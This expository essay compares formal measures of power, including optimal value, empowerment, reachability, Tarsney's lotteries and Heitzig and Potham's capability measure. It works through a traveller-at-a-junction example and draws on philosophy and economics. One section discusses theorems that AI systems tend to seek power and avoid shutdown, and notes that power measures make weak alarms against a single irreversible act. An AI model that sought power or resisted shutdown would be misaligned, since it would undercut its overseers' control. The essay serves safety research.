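# Does achieving a goal use up power? Potential and exercised power in formal measures

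## The question and a small example

Researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed several formulas for how much power an agent has, where an agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a robot or a game-playing program. Most of the formulas assume that an agent has power to the extent that it could achieve many different goals, whichever one it had. This matches how people often use the word. Money gives power because it helps with almost any plan, and a person in handcuffs has little power because almost every plan becomes harder. The idea also has an odd consequence, which a small example can show.

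A traveller stands at a junction, J. Three one-way roads lead from J to the towns A, B and C, and each road takes one step to travel. At each step, a traveller at J can stay there or take one of the roads. No road leaves a town. The traveller wants to be in A, so it takes the road there. It has now achieved its goal, but it can only stay in A, because it can no longer reach B, C or J.

Does the traveller have more power than it had at J, less, or the same? It seems to have less, because at J it could have ended up in any of four places and now it can be in only one. Yet nobody took anything from it. It used the road to get where it wanted to go, and it would be strange to say it would have done better to stay at the junction. One might also think it made an even trade, giving up three places it did not want for the one it did.

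### States, goals and rewards

The junction example is a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The junction has four states, and each action has one certain outcome, which makes the example deterministic. A terminal state is one that no action leaves:

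T(s | s, a) = 1 for every action a.

The three towns are terminal, but the junction J is not, because the traveller can stay there as long as it likes or choose to leave.

A reward function R assigns a number R(s) to each state s. The traveller's goal is the function with R(A) = 1 and R(J) = R(B) = R(C) = 0. Engineers use reward functions to train programs, but here they only represent goals. They can express richer goals than "be in A", since they can rank all the states and specify how much better one is than another.

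Most agents prefer to get a reward sooner rather than later. To reflect this, a reward's value is multiplied by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step until it arrives. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 one step away and 0.81 two steps away. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite, because a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

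A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The optimal value of a state s is the largest expected sum of discounted reward that any policy can deliver from there:

V(s) = max over policies of the expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where s₀ = s.

The agent's choices cannot affect the first term in the sum, because that term is the reward of the state the agent is already in.

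Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, read optimal value as the agent's ability to achieve the goal R. Ability to achieve one goal is hardly power, so they put a probability distribution D over reward functions and take the mean:

average optimal value of s = mean of V(s) over reward functions R drawn from D.

In the worked case, each state receives a reward drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, so the distribution favours no state in advance. The paper's own measure, POWER, subtracts the current state's reward from the average and multiplies the result by (1−γ)/γ, so that an agent certain to get a reward of 1 at every later step scores 1. The average gives no special weight to the traveller's wish for A, which is just one of the goals the traveller might have had.

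A state's POWER therefore depends heavily on the distribution D. Turner and colleagues point out that if D puts all its weight on the single goal of being in a particular terminal state, that state has the maximum POWER, even though the agent can never leave it. Their formal results avoid this problem by comparing states across many distributions at once.

### Empowerment and reachability

Two other quantities need no reward function. The older is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 in *Empowerment* as the information-theoretic capacity of an agent's "actuation channel". The agent's actions are like messages sent into the world, and the later state of the world is what is received. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that the actions could transmit to that later state.

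The definition takes two steps. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin has one bit of it, and eight equally likely outcomes have three. The mutual information between an action A and a later state S′ is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

Suppose someone turns a lamp on or off with equal probability. If the switch works, knowing what the person did removes the whole bit of doubt about the lamp. If the switch is dead, knowing it removes nothing. Now suppose that the switch works but the person always leaves it on. There is then no doubt about the lamp to remove, and the mutual information is zero even though the person could darken the room at any time. For this reason empowerment takes the maximum over all ways of choosing actions:

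empowerment of s = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

Here A is a sequence of n actions starting in state s, S′ is the state after the last action, and p(a) is a probability distribution over such sequences. The original definition uses the agent's sensor readings instead of S′, which is equivalent for a traveller who can see where it is. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives a range from zero bits, if the agent's actions have no effect, to log₂ N bits, if the agent has perfect control over which of N distinguishable states comes about.

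In a deterministic world the calculation becomes a matter of counting, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey that shares its short title with the original paper, show. Once the actions are fixed the outcome is certain, so H(S′ | A) is zero and the mutual information is just H(S′). Entropy is greatest when all the possible outcomes are equally likely, and the agent could make them so by choosing evenly among action sequences that lead to different places. Hence

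empowerment of s = log₂ (number of states reachable from s in n steps).

Their example is a maze of ten cells by ten. The agent can move in four directions or stand still, which gives 3,125 sequences of five actions. Many of these end in the same cell or run into a wall, and only distinct end points count. Counting is easier at the junction. Four states are reachable from J, including J itself, and one is reachable from A, for any n of at least one step.

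Reachability concerns a pair of states. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted artificial agents to do their tasks without needless damage, and for that they needed to express how far an action puts other states beyond recovery. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

reach(x, y) = max over policies of the expected value of γᴺ,

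where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and a journey that never arrives contributes zero. A state that lies two certain steps away has reachability γ². One that the agent reaches in a single step half the time, and otherwise never, has reachability γ/2. When γ equals 1 delay no longer matters, and reachability is the best available probability of ever getting there. A state's reachability from itself is 1, the highest possible score, since the agent needs no steps at all.

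Krakovna and colleagues also give a similar example. An agent crossing a room may break a vase by walking into it, which saves only a little time. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs. Both actions are irreversible, but only the second is necessary for the goal. A strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette, however large the reward for it. Taking the road to A is more like breaking the eggs than breaking the vase, because the traveller cannot get what it wants without losing the ability to return.

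### Potential and exercised power

Potential power is what an agent could bring about from now on, whether or not it does. Exercised power is the influence its actual conduct has on what happens. A person who owns a working lamp switch but never touches it has potential power over the lamp and exercises none.

Optimal value, empowerment and reachability all measure potential power, because each formula takes a maximum over what the agent could do rather than describing what it does. For empowerment, Salge and colleagues state that the distribution over actions that achieves this maximum is not the one the agent follows when it acts. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) likewise defines the agent's influence through its potential actions, meaning what it can but need not change.

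Measuring power this way has a sensible motive. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not, and expect most people to say yes even with no bottle to open. They call what the corkscrew provides preparedness, and empowerment is their attempt to measure it. Preparedness is good to have before the event, but the example doesn't settle whether someone who has just opened the only bottle they will ever own is worse off for having opened it.

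A more recent measure, from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), takes some account of the bottle. It represents a goal as the set of states in which a person would have what they wanted. For each goal, it calculates a capability, which is the discounted probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, and then combines the capabilities into a figure for "individual power". If the present state is already in the set, the capability for that goal is 1, so a goal already attained counts in full. Much of what the figure measures is still potential power, because it depends on what would happen under goals the person may not hold.

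Three views of the traveller's position follow from these choices.

- Power is unused capacity, and the traveller gave most of it up by taking the road to A.
- Power includes what an agent has attained, so that being in A belongs in the total beside whatever the traveller can still reach.
- Power is control actually exercised, and the traveller showed it in the step from J to A.

### Why the answer matters for AI

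Some researchers have long suspected that highly capable AI systems would seek power whatever their final goals, because power helps with nearly all of them. Turner and colleagues proved that in MDPs with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. "Most" here means that if we shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting goals favour the option-rich course as favour the other. The theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite models. Turner and colleagues expect the result to extend to trained systems but do not prove it.

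Shutdown is the case that worries people most, and these models usually represent it as a terminal state, which has the same structure as town A. The list of exits is the same for a traveller who has arrived and a machine that has been switched off. Salge and colleagues likewise treat an empowerment of zero as equivalent to the agent's death. This may be the right treatment for modelling shutdown avoidance, but it makes such a measure less suitable as an alarm. An AI system that used everything it had on one irreversible act would score low immediately afterwards, when its effect on everybody else might be greatest.

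The other concern is about people's power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count both sudden and gradual disempowerment of humans among the risks of advanced AI, and propose giving AI systems the objective of keeping human power high and fairly spread. Because people's goals change and are hard to infer, their system is designed to work from the goals people might have, without forming beliefs about what any individual actually wants. Such a system would not take into account that the traveller at J wants A. If its measure of human power falls when somebody takes a one-way road, its objective gives it at least some reason to keep people off one-way roads, including those who have thought about it and want to go.

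Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give some evidence that reasonable measures of power often disagree and that the choice among them matters beyond contrived cases. They describe empowerment as potential influence and Heitzig and Potham's capability as attainment, and they observe that goals are central to the capability measure but absent from empowerment. In simulated random environments one step long, they scored states by empowerment, by individual power and by how much an onlooker could learn about a person's goal from what happens. The scores were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. Although these settings were artificial and very short, an AI system that steers towards the highest-scoring state could end up in quite different states depending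 on which formula its designers had chosen.

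## The view that power is what an agent can still do

Most of the formulas score the traveller lower in A than at J because they count only what it can still do. The case for measuring power this way goes back to a dispute in Greek philosophy about whether people have an ability when they are not using it.

### Having a power and using it

The Megarians were a loose group of philosophers associated with the Greek city of Megara. According to Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, they claimed that a thing can act only while it is acting, so a man who is not building cannot build. Aristotle replies that to be a builder is to be able to build, so on this view a man stops being a builder whenever he puts down his tools. But people get a craft by learning it and lose it through forgetting, accident or the passage of time. A builder who takes a break has forgotten nothing and can start again without new lessons.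 The Megarian view also implies that sighted people go blind many times a day, and that anyone sitting down must sit forever, since a person who is incapable of getting up will never get up.

The example of sitting closely matches the junction. If the Megarians were right, every state would be a terminal state, and the traveller would have no more power at J than in A. Aristotle, however, says a thing is capable of doing something if its actually doing it involves nothing impossible. By this test, the traveller can walk to B from J but not from A, because no road leaves A.

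Steinkrüger and Duncombe (2024), in *The Megaric Possibility Paradox*, doubt that the Megarians believed the claim, and suggest that the Megarians were posing a puzzle about Aristotle's idea of possibility. They also point out that "can" has two meanings. Socrates may have the working sinews and bones he needs to stand up, but be unable to because the ceiling is too low. Similarly, the traveller in A can walk as well as ever but has no road. The philosopher Peter Morriss used "ability" for what a person could do in suitable conditions, and "ableness" for what they can do in their actual conditions. The formal measures are all measures of ableness.

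Ableness can collapse back into the Megarian view. Steinkrüger and Duncombe discuss Jonathan Beere's defence of the Megarians, in which a stick at the bottom of the ocean can't burn. On land it still can't burn, because there is no fire. When someone brings fire, it can't burn until the flame is close enough. We can go on naming missing conditions until the stick is alight. The formal measures stop this regress by holding the present state and the map fixed and letting only the agent's choices vary. A traveller at J who has not decided to go to B still counts as able to go there.

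In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes gave the best-known definition of power as something an agent has before using it. A man's power is "his present means to obtain some future apparent good". Because the good lies in the future, a good he already has does not add to his power. The traveller already in A can also expect to be there tomorrow, but needs no means for that. Hobbes counted strength, prudence and eloquence among the natural powers, and riches, reputation and friends among the instruments people use to acquire more power.

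Later philosophers thought it a mistake to identify power with means. In 1975 Anthony Kenny described two ways of explaining powers away. Hume reduced a power to its exercise when he called the distinction between them frivolous. Descartes reduced powers to their vehicle, which is whatever in a thing makes the power work, when he identified the powers of bodies with their geometry. Morriss developed the point in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), and the two mistakes are now called the "exercise fallacy" and the "vehicle fallacy".

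In *Power*, Lukes (2005) accuses political scientists such as Robert Dahl and Nelson Polsby of the exercise fallacy, because they looked for power in observable decisions and so equated having it with winning. He thinks victories can mislead us about who has power. His example of the vehicle fallacy, which equates power with the means of exercising it, is the United States in Vietnam and postwar Iraq, where it had military superiority without having power. Lukes concedes that the original 1974 essay in his book dealt only with the exercise of power. He later argues that victories and weapons are evidence of power, but that power itself is a capacity its owner may never use.

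Lukes also asks what we need the concept of power for, a question he found only Morriss had asked. One use is practical, since we want to know what other people could do for us or to us. Morriss quotes Brian Barry's remark that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. An official who has just granted the last permit he controls is no longer worth bribing, however much that permit changed. Another use is to assign responsibility. An alibi works by showing that the accused could not have committed the crime, so what matters is what that person could do at the time. This helps the capacity view explain responsibility for past choices. The traveller is still responsible for choosing A, even though it has no choices now, because it had them at J.

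Turner and colleagues take their definition from this tradition. Of philosophers' many accounts of power, they choose the "dispositional" one, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and cite Faridun Sattarov's *Power and Technology* (2019) for it. With uniform random rewards, their measure, POWER, gives every terminal state a score of 1/2, the expected value of one random reward. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one neighbour and stay there scores 2/3, the expected value of the better of two random rewards.

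The arguments against the Megarians and Dahl show that an agent can have a power without using it, but not that an agent has more power the more different things it could do. Lukes thinks it is fairly straightforward to ask whether someone could bring about a given outcome, but much harder to add such abilities up. His capacity to move air by speaking is trivial, while a judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than one who cannot, so any total depends on a judgement about which outcomes matter. If B and C are towns that nobody could have a reason to visit, the traveller who loses them has lost very little. The capacity view therefore needs an account of why unused options are worth having, and economists have one.

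### Menus and investments

In 1979 the economist David Kreps studied a person who chooses a menu today and an item from it later. He assumed that the person can rank all the menus consistently, and that they never prefer a menu to a longer one that contains it. He also assumed that if adding certain items to a menu brings no gain, then adding them to a longer version of that menu brings none either. Kreps proved that such a person ranks menus as if by the formula

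value of menu M = sum over tastes s of p(s) × (largest u(x, s) for any item x in M).

Here s is a taste the person might turn out to have, p(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is how much they would like item x if they had that taste. The person learns their taste and then picks the item they like most from the menu. Average optimal value has the same form, with reward functions in place of tastes and policies in place of items.

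Suppose that the menu is A, B and C, that three tastes are equally likely, and that each ranks the towns differently:

| | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

With all three towns available, the person gets 1 whatever their taste turns out to be, so the full menu is worth 1. A menu of only A and B is worth (1 + 1 + 1/2)/3, or 5/6. A menu of only A is worth (1 + 0 + 1/2)/3, or 1/2. Someone who commits to A before learning their taste gives up half the full menu's value.

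But if the person already knows that they have taste 1, the full menu is worth 1, and so is the menu with only A. Kreps's formula gives flexibility a value only when tastes are uncertain, and the traveller knows what it wants. Someone who still thinks that the traveller has lost something can reply in two ways.

The traveller's tastes can change after the choice. If the traveller has a 10% chance of waking up in A with taste 2, being in A is worth 0.9, while having all three roads still open would be worth 1.

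The uncertainty also need not be the traveller's. An onlooker who does not know where the traveller wants to go can still judge how well placed it is by averaging over the possible destinations. Kreps inferred the tastes in his formula from the person's own ranking of menus, whereas in Turner and colleagues' measure a researcher chooses the distribution over goals. By the researcher's measure, the traveller can lose power on a journey that leaves it no worse off by its own standards. That result is reasonable if the measure is for people who don't know the agent's goals, but it doesn't show that the journey harmed the agent.

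Economists also have a theory of what happens when someone uses an option. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), treat an opportunity to invest as an option, meaning a right, without any obligation, to pay a cost and receive an asset. In their opening example, a firm can pay $1,600 for a factory that will make one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the two courses have these expected values:

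invest now: −1,600 + 200 + 200/1.1 + 200/1.1² + … = 600

wait a year and invest only if the price rises: ½ × (−1,600/1.1 + 300/1.1 + 300/1.1² + …) ≈ 773.

Investing now would gain $600 but use up an option worth $773. Dixit and Pindyck therefore count the lost option's value as part of the cost of investing, and a firm that leaves it out will invest too early.

Now suppose the firm waits and the price rises. The factory is worth $3,300 and costs $1,600, so the option is worth $1,700. When the firm invests, it exchanges the option for a factory with a net value of $1,700. It has one fewer decision to make but is exactly as rich as before. The traveller's position is similar if it is sure that it wants A, since waiting at J would only delay its arrival. Options theory counts both the option and the asset, while the view that power is unused capacity counts only the option. Counting only the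 option is the right way to assess what the firm can still decide, but it gives little information about how well the firm has done.

### Power as a set of attainable lotteries

Kreps's formula needs probabilities for tastes, and Turner and colleagues' measure needs a distribution over goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a definition that needs neither. He works with decision trees, which are branching diagrams of choices and chance events that end in outcomes. A strategy settles what the agent will do at every choice, and so gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls the resulting set of probabilities a lottery. If L(t) is the set of all lotteries that an agent at the start of tree t could obtain, then

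t gives at least as much power as t′ if every lottery in L(t′) is also in L(t).

It gives strictly more if L(t) also contains lotteries that L(t′) lacks.

The outcome here is the place where the traveller ends up. From J it can reach any of the four places with certainty, and by tossing coins before it sets out it can give them any probabilities it likes, so L(J) is the set of all possible lotteries. Tarsney calls this absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. One step later, in A, the only lottery left in L(A) is the certainty of being in A. L(J) contains that lottery and others, so the traveller has strictly less power in A than in J. In Tarsney's framework, an agent that has died also has only one lottery available.

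Tarsney asks whether AI agents with unknown goals would tend to choose power. He imagines an agent whose preferences come from a probability distribution that favours no outcome in advance and rules out almost no set of preferences except indifference to everything. If one tree gives strictly more power than another by inclusion, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the first. We can calculate the probability that it chooses J over A if ties for the agent's favourite place have probability zero. A is its favourite of the four places with probability 1/4, in which case J and A are equally good to it and it picks at random. Otherwise it prefers J, so it chooses J with probability 3/4 + 1/8, or 7/8.

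The traveller is in the minority to whom the choice makes no difference, since moving to A is a loss for three of the four possible favourites but not for the traveller's own. Under Tarsney's more demanding definition of power, the larger set of lotteries must extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Any agent that is not indifferent to everything will almost surely choose more power of this kind. J does not have more of it than A, because A already guarantees being in A and no lottery can improve on that.

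The ranking also depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose an outcome is the traveller's whole history, including where it was at noon. A traveller in A at noon can then have outcomes that a traveller still at J at noon cannot, and vice versa, so neither set of lotteries includes the other and the definition does not rank them. Tarsney also considers a looser definition that lets us relabel the outcomes before comparing the sets. On that definition J again ranks above A, because only the shape of the set matters, not which outcomes are in it. He accepts that power in the ordinary sense can mean the ability to bring about what one wants, but he ignores wants because he hopes to predict agents whose wants nobody knows.

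### A winner with nothing left to do

Chess is a hard case for this view because, after checkmate, a measure of what the players can still do in the game cannot distinguish winning from losing. Neither player has a move left. The winner's only lottery is a certain win, and the loser's is a certain loss. Neither player's set of lotteries includes the other's, so inclusion does not rank them, and the two sets count as equal if we may relabel the outcomes. With uniform random rewards, POWER is also 1/2 at both final positions.

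A defender of this view can reply that the measure was never supposed to distinguish the winner from the loser. The result shows who won, while the players had power over the game only during play. The winner may well get prize money and invitations that the loser doesn't, and these are real options, but they lie outside the game. A model that ends at checkmate omits them, and we can include them by using a larger model without changing the definition of power.

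A conqueror with nothing left to conquer is different, because he may have "nothing left to do" only in the sense that he wants nothing more. He could still divide his empire, free it or burn it, so on the capacity view he has enormous power even if he never uses it. Hobbes doubted that people ever run out of wants. He describes kings who, after securing their power, turn to some new desire, such as fame from new conquests, or ease. He also thought that people seek more power partly because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping the means to live well that they already have. A conqueror with surviving rivals needs power to hold what he has won, but the traveller in A does not, because nobody in the example could take away what he has.

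Lukes includes the ability to resist change in his general definition of power, and he allows for passive powers that people have regardless of their will. One could therefore say that the traveller in A has a perfect power to stay there. But a defeated chess player would have an equally perfect power to stay defeated, so counting such powers does not give the winner more power than the loser.

Suppose the conqueror sets up a political order that nobody, including himself, can ever change. Everything afterwards goes as he chose, but he can no longer affect any of it. A defender of the capacity view can say that he had immense power when he founded the order, that he used it, and that he remains responsible for the result. This is consistent, and it explains why nobody would now have a reason to bribe him about it. But the defender must also accept that the conqueror now has no more power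 over the order than his prisoners do.

### Spending power as one spends money

A comparison with money makes this easier to accept. A woman who buys a house with her savings has less money than before, but nobody finds that paradoxical or assumes she is worse off. We use "money" for what she can still spend and "wealth" for everything she owns. If power is like money, the traveller spent its power on being in A and the conqueror spent his on an empire, so it is not surprising that agents which gather options go on to spend them.

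The comparison works for the traveller up to a point. When the woman pays for the house, the seller receives what she spends, whereas nobody receives the traveller's lost roads. Money also has a unit, so we can say how much the house cost, but power often has none. Suppose, to adapt an example from Tarsney, that an agent can have one of two kinds of influence over four outcomes. With the first it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. With the second it can raise any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first, because it can avoid the disaster for certain. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that, without further assumptions about goals, no complete ranking of situations by power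 can predict which one an agent will probably choose. If an agent gives up one kind of influence for the other, there may be no answer to how much power it has used up.

The political scientist Keith Dowding argues, against Morriss, that it is not a fallacy to measure power by resources if we measure the resources relationally. What a sum of money can do depends on how much other people have, so its owner can lose power without spending anything.

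The more serious difficulty is that people use many of their powers without using them up. Aristotle's builder can finish one house and start the next with the same skill, and a judge who passes a sentence today can pass another tomorrow. Unlike money, skills can also be lost through disuse. Aristotle lists forgetfulness and time among the causes of their loss. Some powers even grow with use. Hobbes compares power to fame, which increases as it goes on, and to falling bodies, which move faster the further they travel. A general who wins a battle and takes over the defeated army has achieved his goal and can now do more than before. If power is what an agent can still do, then achieving a goal can add to it as well as use it up.

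## The view that goals already attained count as power

On the capacity view, the traveller in A gets no credit for being where it wanted to be. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power does give such credit. Their inspiration was the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which measures how well off people are by what they are able to do and be.

### Capability for a single goal

Each goal is a set of states, so "be in A" is the set {A} and "be in A or B" is the set {A, B}. If C(s, g) stands for a person's capability for goal g in state s, then

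C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g

C(s, g) = γ × expected value of C(s′, g) if s is not in g and a next state s′ follows

C(s, g) = 0 if s is not in g and s is terminal.

The expected value depends on how the person would act if they wanted g. An AI system using the measure would need a model of this behaviour, which could allow for habits and mistakes, but we can assume that the traveller never takes the wrong road. With γ = 0.9, the traveller's capability for being in A is 0.9 at J, 1 in A and 0 in B.

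The most important of the six axioms behind this formula here is C3, the "upper bound" axiom, which sets capability at 1 in any state that satisfies the goal and below 1 in every other state. Heitzig and Potham justify the "below 1" part on the grounds that goals can become irrelevant over time, so a goal not yet reached is worth a little less than one already reached. They give no separate reason for the 1, but the formula depends on it. The traveller's capability of 0.9 at J is the 1 in A discounted by one step, so if capability in A were 0, it would be 0 at J too.

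Heitzig and Potham present most of the other axioms without argument. Capability depends only on the probabilities of the possible courses of events, and it is zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal. It rises continuously with the capabilities the person may have one step later, and it obeys an independence condition like the one in expected utility theory. These axioms still allow many formulas. They chose the simplest and called the choice pragmatic, because they thought it more honest than adding axioms they would find hard to defend. The discounted probability of attaining a goal is therefore partly a convention.

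Another axiom, "coverage" or G1, requires every state to belong to at least one goal on the list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham describe this as a very weak form of agnosticism about what people want, and it keeps a person's power from falling below zero. They also need it for a proof because without it, they note, one of their later axioms would make everyone's power zero everywhere. In the 2025 version of the measure, they had a more practical reason. The AI system's reward involves dividing by a total of each person's capabilities, so the reward could be infinitely bad if that total could be zero.

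Coverage and the upper bound together ensure that everyone always has a capability of 1 for at least one possible goal, because whatever state they are in satisfies some goal they might have had.

### From capabilities to bits

Individual power combines a person's capabilities for all the goals on the list:

I(s) = log₂ of the sum over goals g of C(s, g)^ζ.

Seven more axioms produce this formula. The names of the goals make no difference, and neither does adding a goal that the person cannot reach. More capability for any goal means more power, and goals that the person can achieve equally well in two situations do not affect which situation ranks higher. Delaying everything equally leaves the ranking of situations unchanged. If a person faces two independent situations, their total power is the sum of their power in each, which is why the formula contains a logarithm. Under the remaining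 axiom, reliable capabilities are worth more than unreliable ones, so a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. This forces the exponent ζ to be greater than 1.

Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2. Their main argument compares three situations with k possible outcomes, each of which is a goal. A person who can bring about any outcome they choose has log₂ k bits of power. If the same outcome happens whatever the person does, they have 0 bits. If chance picks the outcome, with equal probabilities that the person cannot affect, they have (1 − ζ) log₂ k bits. Heitzig and Potham interpret this last case as one in which nature is all-powerful and the person powerless, and they think its value should be as far below zero as the value for full control is above it. This requires ζ = 2.

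This argument fits badly with coverage, which rules out negative scores. Their example allows a score below zero only because the starting state belongs to no goal on the list. Their other reason is that a related information-theoretic quantity takes a simple form when ζ = 2. The comparison is still revealing, because Heitzig and Potham say that neither the person nor nature has any power over the outcome that happens regardless, which is the traveller's position in A.

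### The junction under different lists of goals

The framework assumes that no state can occur twice, so for this calculation the traveller has to leave J after one step. Suppose first that there are four possible goals, each consisting of a single state. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2,

I(J) = log₂ (1 + 0.9² + 0.9² + 0.9²) = log₂ 3.43 ≈ 1.78 bits

I(A) = log₂ (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) = 0 bits.

The 1 in the first line comes from the goal of being at J, which the traveller has already attained. With these goals, the journey reduces the traveller's power under the measure, as it does on the capacity view. Being in A adds 1 to the sum, but this brings the total only to zero bits. This drop is one reason an assistant that maximised the measure would ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible request.

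If we add two goals, "be in A or B" and "be in A or C", the traveller in A has attained both, as well as the goal of being in A. Its score is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, although it still cannot do anything. The table gives the results in bits for this and two other cases.

| Possible goals | γ | J | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four single states | 0.9 | 1.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus "A or B" and "A or C" | 0.9 | 2.34 | 1.58 | 1 | 1 |
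| The same, plus "A or B" and "A or C" | 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.58 | 1 | 1 |
| Every non-empty set of states | 0.9 | 3.77 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When γ is 0.5, the traveller gains power by going to A, because the three goals it has attained there count in full, while each of the five goals ahead of it at J counts for only a quarter. So an impatient enough traveller can gain power by entering a place where it can do nothing further.

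There is a case for the 1.58 bits. Suppose town A has a hospital and a school, B has only a hospital, and C has only a school. The goal "be in A or B" then means living in a town with a hospital, and "be in A or C" means living in one with a school. An onlooker who doesn't know what the traveller wants has good reason to prefer that it end up in A, which would satisfy more of the wishes it might have. With single-state goals, all three towns score zero, so the measure doesn't show this difference. Average optimal value, before Turner and colleagues subtract the current reward, also includes what an agent's present state provides.

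However, the result looks like a counterexample to treating the formula as a measure of power. The formula also gives a score of log₂ 3 to someone who can choose between three different goals and be sure of attaining the one they pick. The traveller in A has no such choice. It has attained three goals at once because all three describe the same place, and it would have attained them even if somebody had carried it there asleep. The formula adds up capabilities without distinguishing goals that a person could choose between from descriptions that one state satisfies together. For someone who cannot act, the sum measures how well their situation would suit a person with unknown wishes, which is worth knowing but is closer to welfare than to power.

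The score also depends on how finely we divide up the goals. If every set of states is a possible goal, each town scores 3 bits, because A, B and C each belong to eight of the sets. Suppose we add the Moon to the model as a fifth state that nobody can reach. "Be in A or on the Moon" is now a possible goal, and the traveller in A has attained it. There are eight new goals of this kind, and they raise the score in A to 4 bits. The axiom about unreachable goals does not prevent this, because the traveller has already attained all eight.

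Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the measure if some goals are much broader than others or come in many more variations. One remedy they suggest is to make each single state a goal and allow no others, as in the first row of the table. They had considered a similar restriction in their 2025 paper and rejected it, partly because the score then depends on how detailed the model is. For example, if the model distinguishes the north of A from the south and the road lets the traveller choose between them, the score at J rises to about 2.08 bits, even though the world has not changed.

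The 2025 paper suggested instead dividing the terminal states into non-overlapping groups, with one goal for each group. Each course of events then satisfies exactly one goal, so every terminal state scores 0 bits. This avoids the counterexample, but a town with a hospital and a school can never count as meeting two separate goals. A terminal state can have positive power only if goals overlap, so a designer who wants attained goals to add to power must allow the overlaps that produce these odd results.

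### Excluding goals that already hold

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, use the same formula for capability but replace coverage with the opposite requirement, that no goal on the list already holds at the start. They ask how much an onlooker could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens over a fixed number of steps. In their main proof, the onlooker guesses the goal by seeing which one comes true, and no two goals can come true together. If the traveller starts in A and "be in A" is on the list, the onlooker will guess A before the traveller has done anything, whatever the traveller's actual goal is. They exclude such goals to prevent these uninformative guesses.

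This changes the traveller's score in A dramatically. "Be in A" is no longer on the list, and the traveller has no capability for reaching B or C. The sum is therefore zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Scores can also become very low without the traveller's position being completely hopeless. Suppose that it has a 1% chance of getting from A to B and no chance of getting to C. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, its power is

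log₂ (0.01²) ≈ −13.3 bits.

With a 0.1% chance, it would be about −19.9 bits. Under coverage, both scores would be just above zero if "be in A" were on the list.

The two rules suit different purposes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use individual power to calculate a minimum for what the onlooker learns, and they set that minimum to zero whenever the formula would make it negative, so a score of minus infinity does no harm. In Heitzig and Potham's objective for an AI system, if one person had no attainable goals, the total for everybody would be minus infinity, and no gain to anyone else could make up for it. Coverage ensures that nobody's power falls below zero, so the system can still compare its options when somebody has no choices left.

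Neither rule settles whether the traveller in A has any power. The zero in one paper and the minus infinity in the other follow from decisions about which goals to list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that describing goals as histories instead of states does not remove the disagreement. A history has a first moment, and coverage would require some goal to hold already at that moment, which their rule forbids.

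However, their version has a more promising way to give the traveller credit. Some goals are about what happens over a whole period, such as never entering a certain room. A person may be meeting such a goal so far, but it is only certain to come true at the end of the period. "Still be in A at the end" is one such goal, so it can stay on the list even when the traveller starts in A, because the traveller has yet to achieve it. If the corresponding goals for B and C are also on the list, and there is no discounting, the traveller in A has a capability of 1 for staying there and scores 0 bits rather than minus infinity.

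### Holding on to an outcome

Much of the intuitive appeal of counting attained goals as power comes from cases where someone has to keep what they have. A champion who can beat every challenger seems powerful, and so does a government that can survive any likely revolt, though both may want nothing more than what they already have. They seem powerful because others cannot easily take it away.

In *Robustness and Resource Control*, an essay on whether advanced AI systems would seek power, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguish several kinds of power. "Resource control power" is a person's or system's control over things that matter to humanity. An agent has "goal agnostic power" if an observer who does not know its goal would still expect it to get what it wants. It has "goal robust power" if it is well placed to achieve its actual goal in a wide range of circumstances. The formal measures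 discussed so far mostly vary the goal, whereas goal robust power keeps the goal fixed and varies the obstacles the agent may face.

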